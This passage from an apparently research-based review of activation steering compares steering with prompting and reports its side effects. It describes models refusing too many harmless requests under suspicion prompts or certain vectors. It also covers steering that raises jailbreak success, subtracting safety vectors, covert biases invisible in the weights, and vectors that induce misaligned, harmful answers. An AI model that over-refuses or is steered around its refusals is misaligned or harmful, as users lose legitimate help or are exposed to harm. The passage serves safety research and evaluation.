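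They also measured detection, or how well a method identifies texts that contain the concept. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method in AxBench | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
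| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Of the methods in AxBench, difference in means is the closest to CAA, and it scored about a quarter as much as prompting. It differs slightly from CAA because AxBench averages over whole texts instead of answer letters. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the vector may also contain the difference between the two models' styles.

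The gap may also grow with model size. The average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference in means stayed at 0.24. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but much larger models now follow instructions far better than either Gemma.

How badly representation engineering does depends partly on which methods the term covers. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning because it learns its edits from examples of the desired output. But those edits change activations, and Bartoszcze and colleagues include LoReFT in their table of forty methods. By the survey's definition, a form of representation engineering came second and beat LoRA. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction from examples, scored more than twice as high as difference in means. Simple averages did badly, and trained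 interventions did much better but still worse than prompts.

The detection scores also weaken the survey's recommendation to check whether a vector can detect a concept. A linear classifier recognised concepts almost as well as any method but was close to useless for steering, so a vector's success at detecting a concept is poor evidence that adding the vector will produce that concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Steering LLMs?*, they selected and labelled the features with supervision and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. This suggests that the low score above was due in large part to badly chosen or badly labelled features. Prompting still ranks first, because LoRA scored well below it.

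The two comparisons used different tasks. Panickssery and colleagues measured the model's preference between two given answers, which a vector can shift without keeping a paragraph coherent. In AxBench, the model had to write readable text on the right subject, and most of the concepts are easy to request in words. AxBench didn't test whether control holds when a user tries to undo it, and resisting such attempts is one of the main reasons to use something other than a prompt. For ordinary requests, though, the evidence contradicts the survey's claim that steering is more powerful than prompting.

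### Whether the direction matters

A steering vector may change an answer without representing the intended concept, since any large enough disturbance might have the same effect. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested this with a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy, added at one layer of Qwen3 14B. It compared this vector with others on 128 questions, scaling each to cause a KL divergence of about 0.1 on unrelated prompts so that no vector could do better just by disturbing the model more.

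CAA raised the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.23 on average, and reversing the CAA vector changed it by −3.90. None of 320 random directions did as well as CAA, but their average effect was 1.12, about a quarter of CAA's. The size of the effect therefore clearly depends on the direction used.

For the harder comparison, Luo and colleagues built shuffled vectors from the same contrast pairs, randomly keeping or reversing the difference between each pair's activations before averaging. This was meant to remove the concept while keeping everything else about the data. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors beat CAA, giving a p-value of 5/321, or about 0.016. CAA therefore failed at the threshold of 0.01 that they had fixed in advance, though it would have passed at the more common 0.05.

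That failure is weaker evidence against CAA than it seems, because a shuffled vector often still represents the concept. Take three pairs with the differences (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (1, 0). Their average is (1, 0). Reversing only the third gives an average of (0.33, 0), which becomes the original vector again when scaled to full strength. If all the differences pointed in the same direction, every shuffled vector that didn't cancel out would, after rescaling, be either CAA's vector or its exact opposite. CAA would therefore fail the test on a perfectly consistent concept, even though Braun found that agreement between pairs predicts more reliable steering.

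In the experiment, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the CAA vector, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Because those four were so similar to the CAA vector, their success doesn't show that CAA missed the concept. The experiment does show that much of the effect doesn't require CAA's exact direction, since vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 produced 73 percent of it on average.

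Vectors could pass a different version of the test, which reversed exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these passes held under slightly looser statistical assumptions.

Luo and colleagues also found that CAA moved the preference by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction on at least seven of the 128 sycophancy questions. Anti-steerable examples therefore also occur in a newer model than those Tan and colleagues used.

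Another experiment tested whether steering against sycophancy makes a model more truthful or just more likely to disagree. It used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Two models and two scoring methods gave four tests. Steering improved scores when the user was wrong in all four tests, the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered scores when the user was right, which suggests that steering made the model disagree more regardless of the facts.

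When the models answered freely, three human raters found that steering made DeepSeek correct mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no loss when users were right. Qwen's gain was under 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet on a separate set of 1,024 new forced-choice questions, Qwen was the only one of three models whose preference still moved as intended, and none of the three became more accurate. Multiple choice therefore overstated the effect in Qwen and missed it in DeepSeek. A language model could not replace the raters, because it scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement with them and Luo and colleagues had required 0.80.

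## Experiments on side effects and safety risks

A vector that produces the intended behaviour can still make the model worse at other things. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that steering sometimes lowers a model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful its answers are, by as much as 15–20 percent. They also report that large vectors reduce answers to near-random guessing, the extreme case of the quadratic performance loss that Wolf and colleagues derived.

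### The loss on MT-Bench

The survey cites two papers for the 15–20 percent loss. One introduced circuit breakers, which according to the survey preserved performance on standard benchmarks, so it is an unlikely source for a large loss. In the other, *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more cautious about harmful requests. GPT-4 marked the model's answers to MT-Bench's 80 multi-turn questions, on topics such as maths, coding and role play.

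The unsteered model scored 6.53. At three increasing steering strengths, the score fell to 6.24, 6.05 and 4.67, losses of 4, 7 and 28 percent. The survey's range of losses is therefore too high for mild steering and too low for strong steering.

These losses came with little gain in safety. The strongest setting lowered the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) only from 20.3 to 17.6 percent. It did more against a stronger attack, cutting success from 92 to 74 percent. Prompts that told the model to be suspicious blocked more of the ordinary jailbreaks, but they lowered the MT-Bench score to 4.44 or 3.54 because the model refused too many harmless requests.

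### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the model so that steering changes its ordinary answers less. They take harmless chat requests, add a randomly chosen vector at a random strength, and train the steered model to give the same next-token probabilities as the original model without steering:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{v,x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta}^{\,v}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

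Here *x* is a request, *v* is the vector, *P₀* is the original model and *P_θ^v* is the retrained model with the vector added. This training could in theory weaken steering on all requests, but the vectors still worked on jailbreaks, perhaps because those prompts differ from the harmless ones used in training. The training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so the method needs more computation than steering alone, although one run served for several vectors.

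| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | Strength | Successful jailbreaks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 4.67 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Retrained | 0.75 | 17.6% | 5.17 |
| Preference fine-tuning only | 0 | 14.3% | 6.43 |
| Retrained, plus preference fine-tuning | 0.125 | 13.5% | 6.30 |

At a steering strength of 0.5, the retrained model lost 1.5 percent on MT-Bench instead of 7 percent. At 0.75 it still lost about a fifth. The survey reports that the remedy prevented 44 percent of jailbreaks and outperformed LoRA fine-tuning. But the 44 percent figure is for the remedy combined with preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of good and bad answers, and even for that combination the table shows a reduction of only about a third. At a strength of 0.5, the remedy alone prevented 13 percent.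 Preference fine-tuning alone, which used LoRA, prevented more with the same MT-Bench score and no steering.

The remedy worked better against sycophancy. When a user suggested a random answer to a TruthfulQA question, the retrained model chose that answer 68 percent of the time without steering and 35 percent with steering. Accuracy rose from 28 to 41 percent, and the MT-Bench score barely changed.

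Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only the requests that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe. With the better of their two classifiers, the original model kept its full MT-Bench score, but jailbreaks succeeded 20.0 percent of the time, almost as often as without steering.

### What fluency measures miss

Many papers check for damage by measuring fluency, often with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

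$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

The sum runs over the *N* tokens of the text, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token given those before it. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, a serious error in one of them can barely change it. For example, if steering cuts the probability of the one correct number in a 100-token worked maths solution from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other 99 probabilities unchanged, perplexity rises by only about 2 percent, but the model will now usually get the answer wrong.

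Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that a vector that leaves fluency intact on one task may still do damage on others. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of fluency, rose by an average of 6.6 percent across steered models, while the same models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points.

### Choosing strengths under a limit on damage

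Those figures come from a study of how strongly one can steer a model before the damage becomes unacceptable. Earlier work often left this question unanswered. For example, *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reported severe losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but did not systematically vary the steering strength, so weaker steering might have avoided these losses.

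Raj used CAA on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven behaviours were those that Panickssery and colleagues had used, and Raj steered both towards and away from each, which gives 56 combinations. For each model and behaviour, he first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect. He then tried strengths up to 2 in each direction and kept the one with the largest effect that stayed within a limit on capability loss:

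$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_\alpha\ G(\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_k L_k(\alpha)\ \ge\ -\varepsilon$$

*G* is the gain in the intended behaviour. *L_k* is the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark *k*, and ε is the limit, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The three protected benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a scene). If no strength both met the limit and improved the intended behaviour, the procedure set the strength to zero.

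Raj then tested each setting on new questions without adjusting it further. To pass, a setting had to show a clear behavioural gain and stay within the limit on all three benchmarks.

| Limit on loss | Nonzero settings | Passed both tests | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

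At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings kept their behavioural effect, so nearly all the failures were in capability. Steering changed the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points when Raj chose the settings and 12.4 points on the new questions.

The strict 1-point limit is hard to meet even for a harmless vector, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a vector changes 4 percent of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, improving half of them and worsening the other half. Its average effect is zero, but the confidence interval still extends down to about −1 point. The low pass rate at 1 point is therefore partly due to the size of the benchmarks. This explanation is weaker at 3 points, where more than a quarter of the settings still failed.

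Raj also compared CAA with random vectors and with vectors built from shuffled contrast pairs, much as *SteerCheck* did. CAA beat all or nearly all of its 20 shuffled vectors at 72.5 percent of the settings. This result is more useful than the controls' average effect, which was near zero. A random vector is as likely to push away from a behaviour as towards it, so even large effects would cancel out in the average.

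### Damage outside the protected tests

The drop on GSM8K occurred at the 3-point limit, with settings chosen to protect scores on the other benchmarks. Raj used only 64 GSM8K problems, so each answer changes the score by 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 results showed a clear loss on their own. The average is better evidence than any single result, although all 56 results rely on the same 64 problems. Stronger steering also tended to reduce accuracy more. One possible reason for the contrast is that the protected benchmarks are all multiple choice, while GSM8K requires a written solution, in which an early mistake can make the later steps wrong.

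Free text exposed another gap. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4 without knowing which model had been steered or how:

| Behaviour in free text | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Raj could raise or lower sycophancy by steering, but he could only lower refusal. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way he steered. He dropped 12 of 288 sets of answers because Llama 3.1 never stopped generating text for at least one answer in each, so the table leaves out some of the worst failures.

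Raj did not check the judge against human raters, which is a real weakness because the AI judge in *SteerCheck* failed. He warns that larger models and other steering methods may behave differently.

### Interference between behaviours

Bartoszcze and colleagues cite no test of their claim that vectors added together interfere with each other. Raj tested the simpler question of how steering one behaviour changes another. He scaled the vectors to a fifth of the typical activation length and measured all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in each of the four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements.

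Steering one behaviour tended to raise another if their vectors pointed in similar directions, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. The size of the overlap was almost unrelated to the size of the side effect, with a correlation of 0.04, so a researcher can't rule out interference by checking that two vectors are nearly at right angles.

The average side effect was small. It peaked at 3.6 percentage points about 42 percent of the way through the layers and was between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. The peak was also at the depth that Raj's procedure most often selected for steering both Llama models and Mistral, so in those three models the layers that give the most control may also be the ones where behaviours interfere most.

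### Side effects compared with prompting

A loss of capability from steering matters less if the alternatives reduce capability as much. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. As in *AxBench*, the models had to work a given concept into their answers. Side effects included losses in fluency, knowledge, maths and language understanding, and changes in social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

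In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, no activation steering method made the model express a concept more strongly than their main prompting method did without also causing more side effects overall. This result depends partly on how they combined the side effects into one score, and the concepts are easy to request in words, which may favour prompting. Still, it extends the earlier finding in favour of prompts, because fewer side effects could have been a reason to prefer steering even where prompts control the model better.

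Steering produced stronger effects than prompting, though with drawbacks, and its strength can be adjusted. Methods that learn their interventions generally offered better trade-offs than those that use simple averages. When Yang and colleagues gave the models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often persisted, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

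### Deliberate misuse

Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that anyone who can add a vector that makes a model safer can also subtract it. They also warn that someone could use steering to introduce a bias that users would not notice, or could accidentally amplify a bias the model already has. They call for ways to detect tampering and to make beneficial changes hard to reverse.

Steering can also suppress legitimate speech. In one of the survey's examples, a vector meant to reduce toxicity also represents avoiding controversial topics, so adding it would make the model avoid discussions that are not toxic. A poor choice of contrast pairs is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it.

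These risks come mainly from people who can access a model's activations because they run it or have its weights. They can usually fine-tune the model as well, so steering mainly lets them do similar things with fewer resources. However, a steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting the weights alone would not reveal it.

### Accidental damage to safety

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that vectors with no obvious connection to safety can make a model less safe. They built CAA vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy, and tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmful requests. Depending on the vector, the success rate of attacks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually under 15 points.

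The trait's name was a poor predictor of how steering affected safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally weakened safety, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs strengthened it. A better predictor was how far the vector pointed along the model's refusal direction, a direction in its activations that affects whether it refuses requests. Under one type of attack, this overlap explained at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, but almost none in the 3B model.

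That correlation does not show that overlap is the whole cause. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average change in attack success shrank by only 15 to 25 percent in the larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

Vectors that strengthened safety could also have drawbacks. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights overlapped positively with the refusal direction and made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Overlap also had a larger effect in bigger Qwen models, so larger models are not necessarily safer to steer. But the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this applies to frontier systems.

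A follow-up gives the survey's optimism some support. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for the part of each vector that did the damage instead of assuming that it lay along the known refusal direction. Their method removes one learned direction while limiting both the loss of the intended effect and any rise in false refusals. They tested it on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average success rate of attacks:

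| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept an average of 88 to 113 percent of the original effect, depending on the model, and also held up against three kinds of attack not used in training. False refusals of borderline requests rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors.

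In a test on Llama, removing both limits on side effects raised false refusals by 50 points and eliminated the intended effect. Li and Kasneci chose three behaviours that are especially easy to steer, so the repair may work less well on weaker vectors.

### Steering and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model without that training. They derived vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure code and added them to the original models.

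On one benchmark of harmful requests, the unmodified Qwen3.5 27B gave no answers that were both harmful and coherent. It gave such answers to 20 percent of requests after fine-tuning and 23 percent with steering. Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning in all six models. In Qwen2.5 32B, the rates were 58 percent with steering and 22 percent with fine-tuning. Very strong steering brought the rate in Qwen3.5 27B back to zero, but only because all but 4 of its 313 answers were too incoherent to count.

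The term "emergent misalignment" may be too strong here. Cao and colleagues note that earlier work distinguishes it from ordinary jailbreaking, because a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harm. Their main benchmarks consist of such requests, so the results are stronger evidence of weakened refusal than of a general change in the model's behavior.

The source of the vectors also matters. The harmful vectors came from deliberately unsafe training rather than ordinary contrast pairs, and vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code caused no comparable harm. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is not inherently unsafe, but that safety tests should cover a model together with any vectors its operator adds.
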